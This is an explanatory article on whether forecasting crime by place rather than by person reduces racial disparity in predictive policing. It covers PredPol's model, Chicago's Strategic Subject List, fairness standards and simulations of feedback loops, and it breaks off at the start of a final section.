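# Predicting places instead of people: does it remove racial disparity from predictive policing?

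## Two ways to predict crime, and the case for predicting places

Predictive policing is the use of statistics to estimate where and when crime is likely to happen, or who is likely to commit or suffer it, so that police can act beforehand. The US Department of Justice defined it similarly in a December 2024 report on artificial intelligence in criminal justice, and added that the models estimate the general likelihood of crime and do not predict specific crimes. For example, a forecast can rank one block as riskier than another for tonight's shift, but it can't predict that a particular car will be stolen.

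American police departments began using predictive policing around 2009, and one of the main objections to it concerns race. The models learn from police records, which partly reflect where officers patrolled and whom they stopped. If officers have watched Black neighbourhoods more closely than white ones, a model built on their records may send still more officers there. Supporters of place-based forecasting respond that models should score places instead of people. They argue that a model using only the time, place and type of past crimes contains no one's name or race, and so has little basis for discriminating. This argument depends on several claims about the data and about what patrols do, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

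### People and places

Person-based prediction scores named individuals by their estimated risk of committing or suffering a crime. It is based on the observation that a small share of people account for a large share of serious violence. Analysts score people on characteristics associated with later offending. Cutler (2024), in *Development of and Concerns Regarding Predictive Policing Practices*, gives mental illness and a history of violence as examples. The best-known American case is Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which scored residents for their risk of being involved in violence.

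*Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted* (Wilding and Burgess, 2026) reports that Avon and Somerset Police in England built at least 23 predictive models. One is still in use, in an app the force designed to hold data on around 300,000 people. According to audit data from July 2025, this model identifies only one in three of the people who go on to offend, and one in four of the people it flags do not offend.

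People usually cite Pasco County, Florida, as a warning against predicting who will commit crimes. From 2011 the sheriff's office used an algorithm to flag likely future offenders, some of them children, and repeatedly sent deputies to their homes, often at night. According to a July 2026 review by the R Street Institute, a US think tank, the office settled a civil-rights suit in 2024, agreed to pay $105,000 to four residents and acknowledged that it had violated residents' constitutional rights. Predicting places doesn't produce a list of people to harass, though officers can still harass people in the flagged areas.

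Place-based prediction estimates the risk of crime in small areas, often for a single shift. It grew out of environmental criminology, the study of how surroundings make crime easier or harder, and the older practice of sending extra patrols to hot spots, small areas with a large share of a city's recorded crime. At a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the legal scholar Andrew Ferguson described three early designs. One borrowed from seismology and treated a burglary like an earthquake that may have aftershocks. Another combined past crime with the season, the day of the week, holidays and sporting events. The third, risk terrain modelling, mapped physical features that tend to attract trouble, such as petrol stations open late at night. The earthquake model became PredPol, a commercial product from a collaboration between the Los Angeles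 Police Department (LAPD) and the University of California, Los Angeles, around 2010. PredPol became the most widely used predictive policing software in the United States.

Reliable counts of either kind of tool are scarce, partly because American police departments can often adopt them without disclosing it. Cutler ranked place-based prediction as the most widely practised type in 2024 and person-based prediction second. By 2026, according to the R Street Institute, standalone products had become much less common and vendors were building prediction into broader police software. One such vendor is SoundThinking, which absorbed the clients of PredPol (by then renamed Geolitica). SoundThinking (2025) announced that the customer base of its patrol software, ResourceRouter, had more than doubled in 2024, but gave no number. Amnesty International UK found in February 2025 that 32 UK police forces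 had used place-based tools and 11 had used person-based ones.

Person-based prediction is still in use, and some officials want more of it. Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI* (2026) describes a planned crime map of England and Wales and a proposal by Andy Marsh, head of the College of Policing, to identify the 1,000 men who pose the highest risk to women and girls. In the United States, the news site 404 Media found that Border Patrol units analyse people's financial activity to choose drivers for local police to stop, as Techdirt's *predictive policing* page reported in September 2026.

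### From crime reports to prediction boxes

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes the procedure behind PredPol as the researchers ran it in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. They first divided each police division into cells of 150 by 150 metres, roughly the size of a city block in Foothill, one of the Los Angeles divisions. With enough data, smaller cells could fit the pattern of crime better, but many tiny cells are harder to patrol than a few larger ones.

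Once an hour, software on the police server sent out the date, time, type and address of new crime reports, and a program assigned each report to its cell. In Los Angeles, the program used only reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. At four each morning, it calculated a risk score for every cell from the previous 365 days of reports. The 20 cells with the highest scores became prediction boxes, which commanders asked officers to patrol. Officers received the map on paper at roll call. Their instructions were to "get in the box" when they had time to spare, and they could decide what to do there. The next morning's run included any new reports. If patrols themselves produce some of those reports, the result can be a feedback loop, in which predictions direct patrols and the records from those patrols shape the next predictions.

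The risk score comes from a self-exciting model, meaning one in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. For cell *n* at time *t* the score is

$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_i)}$$

where the sum runs over the past crimes recorded in that cell and $t_i$ is the time of each one.

- $\lambda_n(t)$ is the expected rate of recorded crime in the cell, for instance per day.
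- $\mu_n$ is the cell's background rate. It is high where the past year brought many reports, and it does not change from day to day.
- $\theta$ is the average number of further crimes that one crime directly sets off. It has to be below 1, or the aftershocks would never die out.
- $\omega$ sets how fast the extra risk fades. Its inverse, $1/\omega$, is the average delay between a crime and an aftershock.
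- $e^{-\omega(t - t_i)}$ equals 1 at the moment of the crime and shrinks towards zero as time passes.

For example, suppose $\theta$ is 0.2 and $\omega$ is 0.1 per day, so that a new crime adds 0.02 to its cell's score and the effect fades over a couple of weeks. One cell has a background rate of 0.03 and no recent crime, so it scores 0.03. A second cell has a background rate of only 0.01 but had burglaries yesterday and three days ago. These add about 0.018 and 0.015, raising its score to 0.043, above the first cell's. If neither cell has another crime in the next two weeks, the second cell's score falls to about 0.018, below the first cell's again.

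The split between a lasting part and a fading part has a basis in criminology. *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017) connects the lasting part to chronic differences between places, and the fading part to retaliation and to "near repeats", which are further crimes close by and soon after. In the 2011 version of the model, a crime also raised the risk at nearby locations, but in the 2015 formula it raises only the score of its own cell. Nobody can observe which burglaries are aftershocks, so the program estimates it. It starts with provisional values of $\mu$, $\theta$ and $\omega$ and uses them to calculate how likely each crime is to be part of the background or an aftershock of each earlier crime in its cell. It then recalculates the three values from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the values barely change.

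The formula has no term for income, ethnicity or anything else about residents, but both parts of the score come from crime records. Mohler and colleagues estimated even the part that represents the lasting character of a place from recorded events, without census data or the locations of crime attractors. For this reason, *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) describes PredPol as predicting where police will receive reports of incidents or discover them, which may differ from where crime will happen. Blocks with a long record of reports also tend to stay on the map, and the boxes moved less than the aftershock idea might suggest. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, 97% of one day's boxes reappeared the next day, and about three quarters were still there 15 days later.

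### The argument for places

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler present much of the supporters' case in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018). Brantingham and Mohler disclosed that they were co-founders and directors of PredPol. The criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe of Temple University offered a broader defence at the National Academies workshop. Together, their arguments rely on five premises, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

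The least controversial argument for predicting places is that crime clusters in a few of them. In Maidstone, Kent, Mohler and colleagues drew boxes over 0.11% of the land, did not show them to the officers on patrol, and found that 9.8% of the target crimes fell inside. Random boxes would have contained about 0.1%. The clustering was much weaker in the Southwest division of Los Angeles, where boxes on 1.32% of the land contained 4.7% of the crime. Even there, officers in the boxes were several times more likely to be near a burglary than officers patrolling at random, and residents elsewhere would be spared patrols that achieve little.

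A second premise is that the model needs no personal data. The trial in Kent is good evidence for this, because it compared the algorithm with a human analyst who used such data. The analyst spent three to four hours a day on the task and relied mainly on where chronic offenders and their associates lived and worked. In Maidstone the analyst's boxes caught 6.8% of crimes and the algorithm's caught 9.8%, so leaving out personal data did not reduce accuracy. Critics reply that location can be a proxy for race, carrying information about it without naming it; Cutler raises this about zip codes. Supporters can fairly answer that PredPol uses the address only to assign a crime to a cell. A cell scores highly only if police recorded crimes in it, so the predictions depend on those records.

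Supporters of predicting places distinguish between police-discovered and victim-reported crime. Most drug possession is recorded because officers were there to find it, while most burglary is recorded because a victim or witness told the police. Enforcement bias arises when police watch, stop or arrest people in some places or groups more than their offending warrants. It directly affects drug arrests but has much less effect on burglary reports, since the victim decides whether to call. Brantingham and colleagues concede that a feedback loop may form even with reported crime, but they write that in that case "the self-reinforcement is toward places where citizens are placing calls for service".

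This premise separates the supporters' model from the one their critics usually attack, but it has two limits. The first is reporting bias. Victims in some places report a smaller share of crimes, so those places look safer than they are and patrols go elsewhere. Mohler and colleagues acknowledged that all their target crimes are under-reported. Under-reporting hardly matters for their comparison of two sets of boxes in the same division, but it could matter a great deal for a comparison between neighbourhoods. The second limit is that the premise holds only while departments keep to victim reports. Tools that began with burglary and theft later expanded to gun crime, robbery and assault, and Ferguson told the National Academies workshop that calls for service, arrests and reported crimes can each produce a different forecast. Brantingham and colleagues wrote that pessimism might be warranted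 if the inputs changed to arrests or to offences that police pursue at their discretion.

Supporters also hold that patrol can deter crime without arrests. A burglar who sees a police car may go home. Earlier research on hot spots, which Brantingham and colleagues cite, suggests that the effect lasts for a while after the officers leave and spreads to nearby streets. If so, a good forecast could lower crime without increasing arrests. Ratcliffe and his colleagues tested part of this in Philadelphia by randomly assigning small zones to a marked car, an unmarked car, officers who only knew of the predictions, or policing as usual. Property crime fell by 31% where marked cars patrolled, while violent crime did not change. Ratcliffe stressed that the drop amounted to only three fewer crimes over three months in three grid squares. Forecasts also don't restrict officers to visible patrol. LAPD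 commanders prescribed no tactics inside the boxes, so officers could still choose to stop and search people.

The last premise is that a city can change a place by means other than policing, such as lighting a street or dealing with a vacant building. Risk terrain modelling suits this best, because it lists the features that produced a high score. The R Street Institute cites evaluations in several cities where crime fell after agencies tailored their response to the places the method identified. PredPol's formula is less useful here because it gives a score without a cause. Person-based programmes can also go beyond policing, which makes the contrast between the two approaches weaker than it looks. Focused deterrence programmes give high-risk people a warning together with offers of social services, and most evaluations of them have found clear reductions in violence.

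Ratcliffe told the National Academies workshop that predictive policing should be compared with the policing that came before it: "The comparison point is not no policing." Before algorithms, a sergeant sent extra officers wherever he thought trouble was likely, with his own biases and little transparency. Ratcliffe's early work on shootings in Philadelphia found that over 90% of the people shot were non-white and that more than half were within two blocks of home. For two weeks after a shooting, the risk of another within 400 feet was 33% higher than expected. On this argument, a department that withholds patrols from such blocks for the sake of racial balance fails the people its critics want to protect. Brantingham and colleagues even ask whether police who ignored an accurate forecast for fear of bias would be negligent.

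### What counts as a fair share of patrol

Whether that argument succeeds depends on what a fair distribution of patrol would be. Demographic parity holds that each group should receive patrol in proportion to its share of the population. Another standard, proportionality to crime, holds that each area should receive patrol in proportion to the crime that occurs there. The two standards can conflict even when the data are perfect. For example, a department might have 12 prediction boxes to place in two districts of equal size.

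| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Recorded burglaries | 60 | 20 |
| Prediction boxes | 9 | 3 |
| Boxes per 10,000 residents | 9 | 3 |
| Boxes per recorded burglary | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Suppose that nearly everyone in District A is Black and nearly everyone in District B is white. The department's split is unfair to Black residents under demographic parity, since they get three times as many boxes per head, but it satisfies proportionality to crime if the records are accurate. Moving three boxes from A to B would give each district six and satisfy demographic parity, but District A would then have 0.1 boxes per burglary and District B 0.3. No split can meet both standards as long as burglary per resident differs between the districts.

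Much of the dispute over predictive policing is about this choice of denominator, and each side can be right about its own figures. Amnesty International UK divides by population, citing 24.5 stops and searches per 1,000 Black people in the year to March 2023, against 5.9 per 1,000 white people. Brantingham and colleagues divide by crime, and count a deployment as fair if the share of crimes that lead to an arrest stays the same.

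Proportionality is also hard to judge because it refers to the crime that people suffer, while the department only has data on the crime that police recorded. Suppose victims report three quarters of burglaries in District A and half in District B. If police recorded 60 burglaries in A and 20 in B, the districts suffered 80 and 40, and a proportional split would be 8 boxes to 4. The split of 9 to 3 would still look proportional in the department's data.

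## Chicago: a police list of people and a research model of places

Researchers have used Chicago Police Department records to make predictions about both people and places. From 2012 to 2019, the department scored people with the Strategic Subject List. In 2022, Victor Rotaru, Ishanu Chattopadhyay and colleagues at the University of Chicago published a model that forecasts crime in small areas of the city, and they used it to look for bias in policing. *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (Ziosi and Pruss, 2024) notes that no police department had deployed the model by 2024. There is therefore much more evidence about how the list affected people than about how the place forecasts would affect them.

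### How the list scored people

The first version of the list, which district commanders received in March 2013, estimated a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim from two numbers. According to *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), the program counted how many of the person's associates, meaning people arrested alongside them, later became homicide victims. It also counted the homicide victims among people arrested alongside any of the associates. Only links from the past five years counted, and recent ones weighed more. The developers, at the Illinois Institute of Technology, fitted a quadratic curve, so each extra link added more risk than the one before. For some people with many links, the curve put the odds of being killed at thousands of times those of the general public. This was probably an artefact of the curve, and the developers reported all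 such scores as "500+".

Later versions dropped the network of arrests. According to the city's own data page, *Strategic Subject List*, the version behind the published data ran from 0 to 500 and used eight attributes, which did not include race or sex:

- age at the latest arrest
- times shot
- times a victim of aggravated battery or assault
- arrests for violent offences
- arrests for unlawful use of a weapon
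- arrests for drugs
- gang affiliation
- the recent trend in the person's criminal activity

A high score meant a high risk of involvement in a shooting, but it did not distinguish a likely gunman from a likely victim.

According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the model scored all people, and only people, whom police had arrested at least once in the previous four years. Any offence counted, including speeding. By July 2018 that came to 399,412 people. Someone who had been shot but never arrested received no score, because police records gave victims no unique identifier.

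The department used the scores both to offer help and to punish. Under its Custom Notification Program, police officers, social workers and community leaders visited people at risk, warned them and offered services. Chicago magazine quotes the department's warning that if police later charged someone who had been through this programme, "the highest possible charges will be pursued". District commanders could also use the score as one of ten criteria to choose repeat offenders for tougher prosecution. From 2015 officers wrote scores into arrest reports, and every sworn officer could look them up. The sheriff's office, the mayor's office and prosecutors also received some of the scores.

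### What happened to the people on the first list

The RAND Corporation, a research institute under contract to the police, evaluated the 2013 version. The department had planned to list the 20 highest scorers in each of its 22 districts, plus everyone who scored 500 or more. But headquarters staff also used their own judgement, and the final list of 426 names left out many people with similar scores. Saunders and colleagues used these people as a comparison group. They started from 17,754 people with at least one link to a homicide victim and gave most weight to those who resembled the listed people in age, race, arrest history and risk. The two groups still differed somewhat in their scores and in their more distant links to victims, so the researchers adjusted for both.

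Three of the 426 people became homicide victims within a year. This was 0.7% of the list, over 200 times the rate among Chicagoans with no criminal record, so the model had identified a group at high risk. But Chicago had 405 homicides that year, and the list contained fewer than 1% of the victims. People on the list were about as likely to be shot or killed as the comparison group, so being on it did not protect them. The city's homicide rate also fell no faster than before.

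The list did bring more police attention, making listed people 39% more likely to have a recorded interaction with the police. They were also 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though this estimate rests on only nine arrests among listed people and five in the matched group. The additional police contact did not explain those arrests. The department told the researchers that after a shooting, officers looked at people on the list as possible suspects, even though it was a list of likely victims.

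Part of the problem was that nobody had told commanders what to do with the names. Most only asked officers to contact people on the list. The researchers observed district presentations at police management meetings, and more than two thirds of these did not mention the list. The evaluation therefore can't show whether a list combined with a serious offer of help would have reduced violence.

### What outsiders learned from the formula

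The department refused to publish its algorithm, but in 2017, after a long legal fight with the Chicago Sun-Times, it released data, without names, on nearly 400,000 people it had scored. The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017) used these data to reconstruct the formula by linear regression, which estimates how many points each attribute adds or subtracts when the others stay the same. Age mattered most. Each additional decade lowered the score by about 40 points, and nobody over 30 scored 480 or more. Having been shot or assaulted raised the score much more than arrests for domestic violence, weapons or drugs. Gang affiliation made almost no difference.

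Posadas (2017), in *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?*, reached similar results for Upturn, a research and advocacy group, and found that age alone accounted for about 89% of the variation in scores. A police spokesman had said that people came to the department's attention at 250 points, but she found that 287,404 people, or 72% of everyone scored, were above that. She also found that over 127,000 people on the list had never been arrested or shot, but this is less certain because the Inspector General later wrote that everyone with a score had been arrested. The published data may have covered only some kinds of arrest.

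The highest scores did identify people at high risk. Over a third of those with a score of 500 were involved in a shooting or murder in 2016, although being shot that year would have raised a person's score a little. But the New York Times found that the 1,400 highest scorers accounted for less than 20% of the city's gun violence, although the police chief had said that about 1,400 people were responsible for much of its violence.

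The Sun-Times found that 85% of the people with the maximum score were Black men. Black men were about 15% of Chicago's population, so this looks extremely unequal by the standard of demographic parity. The gap is much smaller when compared with homicide victims, about 72% of whom were Black men in 2017. A model built to find people at risk of being shot will give many young Black men high scores in a city where they are so many of the victims. That can't explain the whole list, because arrests determined who was on it. According to Chicago magazine, 56% of Black men aged 20 to 29 in the city had a score, and the Inspector General found that the demographics of the scored population matched those of people arrested.

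Reconstructing the formula also showed that some obvious corrections would achieve little. Researchers at the University of Illinois at Chicago found that 75% of the people labelled as gang members were Black and 21% Latino, Windy City Times reported. The developers dropped gang affiliation from the model's final version, but it had barely affected the scores, so dropping it could not have changed the racial make-up of the scores much. The label may have done more harm by influencing how officers read the list. One district commander told the Inspector General that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but 16.3% were confirmed gang members.

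### Harms from names and harms from data

Some of these harms were possible only because the list scored named people rather than map cells. They include home visits, scores written into suspects' arrest reports and requests that prosecutors bring more severe charges. Errors also stay with a person. The Inspector General found that nobody had updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so people kept old scores even if they had stayed out of trouble since. They had no way to correct them, as the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois complained in the Star-Advertiser's *Armed with data, Chicago police try to predict who may shoot*.

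Other harms came from the data and could affect forecasts of places too. The model counted arrests whether or not they led to a conviction, so an unjustified arrest could raise someone's score even after a court dismissed the case. If officers made more unjustified arrests in some neighbourhoods than in others, a map based on arrests would show those neighbourhoods as more dangerous than they were. Drug arrests are a particular problem because most follow from police discovering the crime themselves, not from someone reporting it.

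South Side Weekly described a Black teenager from North Lawndale, a neighbourhood on the city's West Side, who had the maximum score. He had four drug-related arrests in four years and had recently been beaten up, but police had never arrested him for violence or a gun offence. A place-based tool would not have scored him, but if it had used the same drug arrests, it could have sent more officers to his street.

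### A model of places, and what 90% means

Rotaru and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using public logs of two groups of crimes. One group was homicide, assault and battery, and the other was burglary, theft and car theft. According to the University of Chicago's announcement, *Algorithm predicts crime a week in advance*, residents are more likely to report these crimes than other crimes, and enforcement bias affects them less than it affects drug crimes and traffic stops.

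The researchers divided Chicago into tiles about 1,000 feet across, a little under two city blocks on each side. They excluded tiles where crime was very rare, leaving 2,205. For each tile, they recorded whether each day had any violent crime, any property crime and any arrest connected with these crimes. They coded each answer as a one or a zero, so a day with five burglaries counted the same as a day with one.

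In PredPol's 2015 formula, a crime raises the risk only in its own cell. The Chicago model lets events in any tile help to predict events in any other. For a given pair of tiles and a given delay, such as 12 days, a small program reads the recent history of the source tile and sorts it into one of a few states. Each state has its own probability of a crime in the target tile 12 days later. For example, two violent days followed by a quiet one might put the program in a state with a probability of 15%, and a quiet fortnight might put it in a state with 4%. The researchers kept a link only if the source tile helped to predict the target better than the target's own past did. They then combined the remaining links in a weighted sum:

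$$R_r(t) = \sum_s \sum_k \omega_{s,k}\, H_{s,k}(\text{history of } s \text{ up to day } t-k)$$

- $R_r(t)$ is the risk score of target tile $r$ on day $t$.
- $s$ runs over the source records, and $k$ over the delays, from about a week up to 60 days.
- $H_{s,k}$ is the probability that the small program for that source and delay gives.
- $\omega_{s,k}$ is the weight of that link, which the researchers chose to make the combined forecast as accurate as possible on past data.

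Chicago had about 2.6 billion possible links. Useful links sometimes connected tiles several miles apart. Links from violent crime remained useful for weeks, while those from property crime faded within about a week. The researchers tested the forecasts by training the model on three years of records and comparing its predictions with records from the following year.

News of the model focused on a figure of about 90%, which the university's announcement called "accuracy". The figure is an average AUC of about 0.9, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that if one randomly picks a day when a tile had a crime and a day when it had none, the model will usually have given the day with the crime a higher score. It doesn't mean that nine out of ten predicted crimes happen.

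Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the model because crime in any one tile is rare. Violent crime occurred on about 8% of tile-days in Chicago, so a forecast of "no violent crime" everywhere would be right about 92% of the time. A patrol commander would care more about how often a warning is correct. The researchers report that at most 46% of the model's warnings of violent crime and at most 43% of its warnings of property crime were correct. These are good results for events this rare, but the test was somewhat lenient because it also counted a forecast as correct if the crime came a day early or late. All of these figures are based on recorded crime, so they can't show whether the model misses crime that victims never reported.

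### Using the model to audit the police

Chattopadhyay did not want police to use the forecasts to swarm neighbourhoods. He described the model as a simulation of the city in which researchers could change one thing and see the effect. The team raised the rate of violent or property crime in the model by up to 10% and examined the number of arrests it predicted a week later. Predicted arrests rose by about 15% to 18% in some areas, most of them well off, and fell by about 36% in the rest of the city.

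The researchers inferred that when crime rises, a police force with limited resources gives priority to wealthier areas and draws officers away from poorer ones. They called this enforcement bias. Critics of predictive policing usually have a different bias in mind, too much policing of poor and Black neighbourhoods. Both can exist in the same place, since officers may stop many young men on a street for drugs and still do little about its burglaries.

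The simulation relies on links the model learned from past records, which are predictive but not necessarily causal, so the team also looked for the pattern directly in the records from 2014 to 2017. Crime in Chicago rises from February to the summer by similar percentages in rich and poor areas. Over the same months, arrests per crime rose in richer areas compared with the city average and fell elsewhere. This is better evidence than the simulation because it doesn't depend on the model being right.

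Another check found that when arrests rose in a wealthy community, they tended to fall the next day in a poorer community beside it. But for each community, the researchers kept only the most negative correlation with any poorer neighbour. A wealthy community usually has more poorer neighbours than a poor one does, so it is more likely to show a strongly negative correlation by chance. The method could therefore produce part of the pattern even if police never moved between communities.

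The data also fit explanations other than a shift of officers towards richer areas, and the researchers had no records of where officers were. Chicago's richer areas include the downtown shopping district, where store guards often catch shoplifters, so more thefts there may lead to an arrest whatever the police do. In areas where people distrust the police, witnesses may be less willing to help, so officers may make fewer arrests with the same effort. A summer rise in domestic assaults would also affect arrests differently from a rise in car thefts. Separating these explanations would require comparing the same type of offence across areas, with data on patrols and response times.

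The researchers had arrest data only for Chicago, although the announcement presents the finding as one about eight American cities. The evidence from the other cities is much weaker. After a simulated rise in crime, the model predicted less recorded crime in poorer areas, and the researchers took this as a sign that police had moved elsewhere. The analysis also compared areas by economic hardship, not by race. The two overlap a great deal in a city as segregated as Chicago, but the size of any racial gap in the police response remains unknown.

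### Different conclusions from the same evidence

Even if the finding is correct and police do respond less to rising crime in poorer areas, it is not obvious what the city should do. Ziosi and Pruss interviewed 18 people, most of them in the Chicago area, about the model and bias in policing. Seven worked for community organisations, six were researchers and five worked in the public sector, including two police officers. The sample is too small to show how common any view is, and fewer than half of the interviewees knew the model directly. But the interviews do show how people can accept evidence of bias and still want opposite things.

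Several researchers and both police officers treated it as a problem of allocation, and thought the city should send more officers to poor neighbourhoods if they get too little protection. A senior academic said that residents of these neighbourhoods ask for more police because they live with high levels of violence, and that the neighbourhoods are both over-policed and under-policed. One officer denied that there was a bias to correct: "We're there because the data says that's where we need to be." He wanted the department to have the tool, but one of the tool's developers did not want it to guide patrols at all.

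People from community organisations mostly saw the bias as a result of segregation and decades of disinvestment. One leader of an organisation for people returning from prison wanted police to stop using such algorithms. Others wanted to use the analysis on the police, and one research group had already used residents' complaints to build a model of police misconduct. Another interviewee thought that older Black residents ask for more police because "it's the only tool they know", and wanted to change the social and economic conditions behind crime, such as wealth and health.

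Much of this disagreement is about whether a patrol is a benefit or a burden. A resident who expects an officer to deter burglars will see fewer officers as neglect, while one who expects the officer to search her son may see it as relief. Neither demographic parity nor proportionality to crime can settle this, because both are rules for dividing patrols, not measures of whether patrols make residents better off. Ziosi and Pruss side with the critics and oppose developing tools like this one. Their interviews don't establish that most residents of heavily policed neighbourhoods agree, and some interviewees said that many residents want more police.

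The model's complexity did not help resolve the dispute. One academic with a PhD said they could barely understand how the researchers had reached their conclusion and doubted it would persuade anyone else. A police officer who also could not follow the model took this as a sign that "smarter minds" had built it. Being far easier to reconstruct did not make the Strategic Subject List fair.

### What changing the unit of analysis achieved

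Rotaru and colleagues scored tiles instead of people, but they also left out drug crimes, which had counted towards people's scores on the police list for years. The comparison therefore can't show that scoring places makes predictions less biased, because the choice of crimes may explain much of the difference. A department could just as easily map drug arrests by tile. Drug crimes can also be left out when scoring people, and the list's developers partly did this by removing drug arrests from its final version. That version still scored only people whom police had arrested.

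Scoring places also loses information that protected some people. Age dominated the list's formula, so a 55-year-old man with an old arrest would usually have had a low score. In a tile with a high forecast, he and a teenager next door are subject to the same patrols, and the officers decide whom to stop. Moving from people to places therefore leaves more of the choice of suspects to officers on the street, whose decisions are harder to record and review.

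One clear advantage of the place-based model is that the crime logs behind it were public from the start, whereas journalists had to fight the city for the data behind the list. But the logs recorded crimes and arrests, not patrols, so even this audit had to infer where the police had gone.

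## Oakland and Baltimore: simulations of the feedback loop

Chicago's logs leave out patrols, so they can't show whether one forecast changes the data used for the next. Researchers have mostly studied feedback loops by simulation. They set the amount of crime in each area, use a model to decide where to send simulated officers, and add whatever the officers find to the records. The results depend heavily on what researchers assume the officers do when they arrive, and those assumptions vary widely.

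### Drug crime in Oakland

The best-known simulation concerns drug crime in Oakland, California. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) wanted to compare police records with the crime that really happened. Most offences have no independent count for individual neighbourhoods, but drug use can be estimated from a national health survey run by officials who have no power to arrest anyone. Lum and Isaac combined the 2011 survey with a synthetic population of Oakland, a set of simulated residents who match the city's real demographics, to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid.

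By these estimates, drug use was spread across the city roughly in proportion to population. But the drug arrests in police records for 2010 clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely non-white and low-income areas that had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on police drug records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have flagged each square. Black residents would have experienced targeted patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups. The patrols would therefore have failed demographic parity and, if the survey estimates are right, proportionality to crime.

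The twofold disparity in this first run comes entirely from the existing records, because patrols had no effect on the number of crimes police discovered. The run therefore had no feedback loop, though people often cite its result as evidence of one. To study the loop, Lum and Isaac ran a second simulation, in which they raised the number of crimes observed in a square by 20% whenever the algorithm sent patrols there and included the extra crimes in later forecasts. The forecasts then put a growing share of the city's drug crime in the targeted squares.

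The 20% figure is an assumption. Lum and Isaac reasoned that officers under pressure to be productive might look for more arrests while on patrol. The simulated officers also find extra crime in proportion to what police had already recorded in a square, rather than to the number of drug users estimated to live there, and they never deter anyone. The second simulation shows that a loop is possible under these conditions, but not how strong one would have been in Oakland.

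One objection to the study is that people don't always use drugs at home. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), Lum replied that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, and cited research suggesting that most drug use happens indoors. The incidents that involved selling may really have clustered on certain streets, which could explain some of the concentration in the records, though hardly all of a 200-fold gap.

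According to The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*, Oakland approved $158,400 over two years for PredPol in its 2015–2017 budget, but the police cancelled the contract. An internal committee had found no credible evidence that the software reduced crime and worried about its effect on minority neighbourhoods.

### Why the loop runs away

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, by Danielle Ensign and colleagues, models the loop as an urn of coloured balls, which makes it possible to prove how the loop behaves in the long run. The urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by district, A or B. Each morning the department draws a ball at random, sends its only officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds a ball for that district, but it adds none for any crimes in the other district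 that day.

Suppose an officer finds a crime on 20% of days in A and on 10% of days in B. Proportionality to crime would give A two thirds of the patrols. Now let $x$ be A's current share of the balls, which is also the chance that the officer goes there. On an average day A gains $0.2x$ balls and B gains $0.1(1-x)$, so A's share of the new balls is

$$\frac{0.2x}{0.2x + 0.1(1-x)} = \frac{2x}{1+x}$$

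If A starts with half the balls, it gets two thirds of the new ones, so its share rises. Once A has two thirds of the balls, it gets 80% of the new ones, and once it has 80%, it gets 89%. A's share of the new balls, $2x/(1+x)$, is larger than its current share $x$ whenever $x$ is between 0 and 1, so the new balls always pull its share upwards, and in the long run it tends to 1. District B ends up with almost no patrols, even though it still has half as much crime as A.

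The department counts A's higher crime rate twice. Officers find more crime per visit in A, and they also visit A more often because of what they found before. On the average path, each time B's count doubles, A's count quadruples. Starting with 10 balls each, the urn develops like this:

| Day | Balls for A | Balls for B | A's share of patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 250 | 40 | 20 | 67% |
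| 1,050 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 3,850 | 640 | 80 | 89% |

With one visit a day, A's share takes more than ten years to reach 89%. With 20 visits a day, it would take a little over six months. The urn keeps all old records, but PredPol uses only the past 365 days, so the balanced starting data would stop slowing the feedback loop after a year.

If officers find crime at the same rate in both districts, the new balls added to the urn match the current shares on average, so the expected split stays the same. A department that begins with 80% of its records from A, because it used to watch A more closely, will on average keep sending 80% of its patrols there. The old bias persists, but the loop doesn't amplify it. If officers find crime at a higher rate in B, patrols eventually shift towards B, however lopsided the early records were.

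In Oakland, estimated drug use was fairly even. An urn with equal rates would preserve the disparity in the records rather than widen it. The disparity would widen only if officers found more drug crime per visit in West Oakland than elsewhere. That could happen even with equal drug use if officers searched more people there, for instance, or if more of the drug use took place outdoors.

Ensign and colleagues also found a correction, in which the department counts each discovery only with a probability equal to the other district's current share of patrol. If A currently gets 80% of the patrols, the department counts 20% of the crimes found in A and 80% of those found in B. On an average day A then gains 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032 balls, and B gains 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.016. This two-to-one ratio matches the ratio of the crime rates. It is the same at any split, because if $x$ is A's share of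 patrol, A gains $0.2x(1-x)$ and B gains $0.1(1-x)x$, and $x(1-x)$ cancels out. On average, two thirds of new balls therefore belong to A, and its share of patrol settles at two thirds.

A department could apply this filter to its data without knowing how its software works. But the filter discards many real discoveries, and the department has to know where its officers actually went. The filter also restores proportionality only to the crime officers find per visit, so if they search people more aggressively in A, it treats the extra crime they find as a higher crime rate.

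### When victims supply the records

PredPol's founders respond to the Oakland study by repeating that most deployed tools use victim-reported crime. Brantingham and colleagues call the study hypothetical but credit it with showing that departments need to check whether predictions lead to biased arrests.

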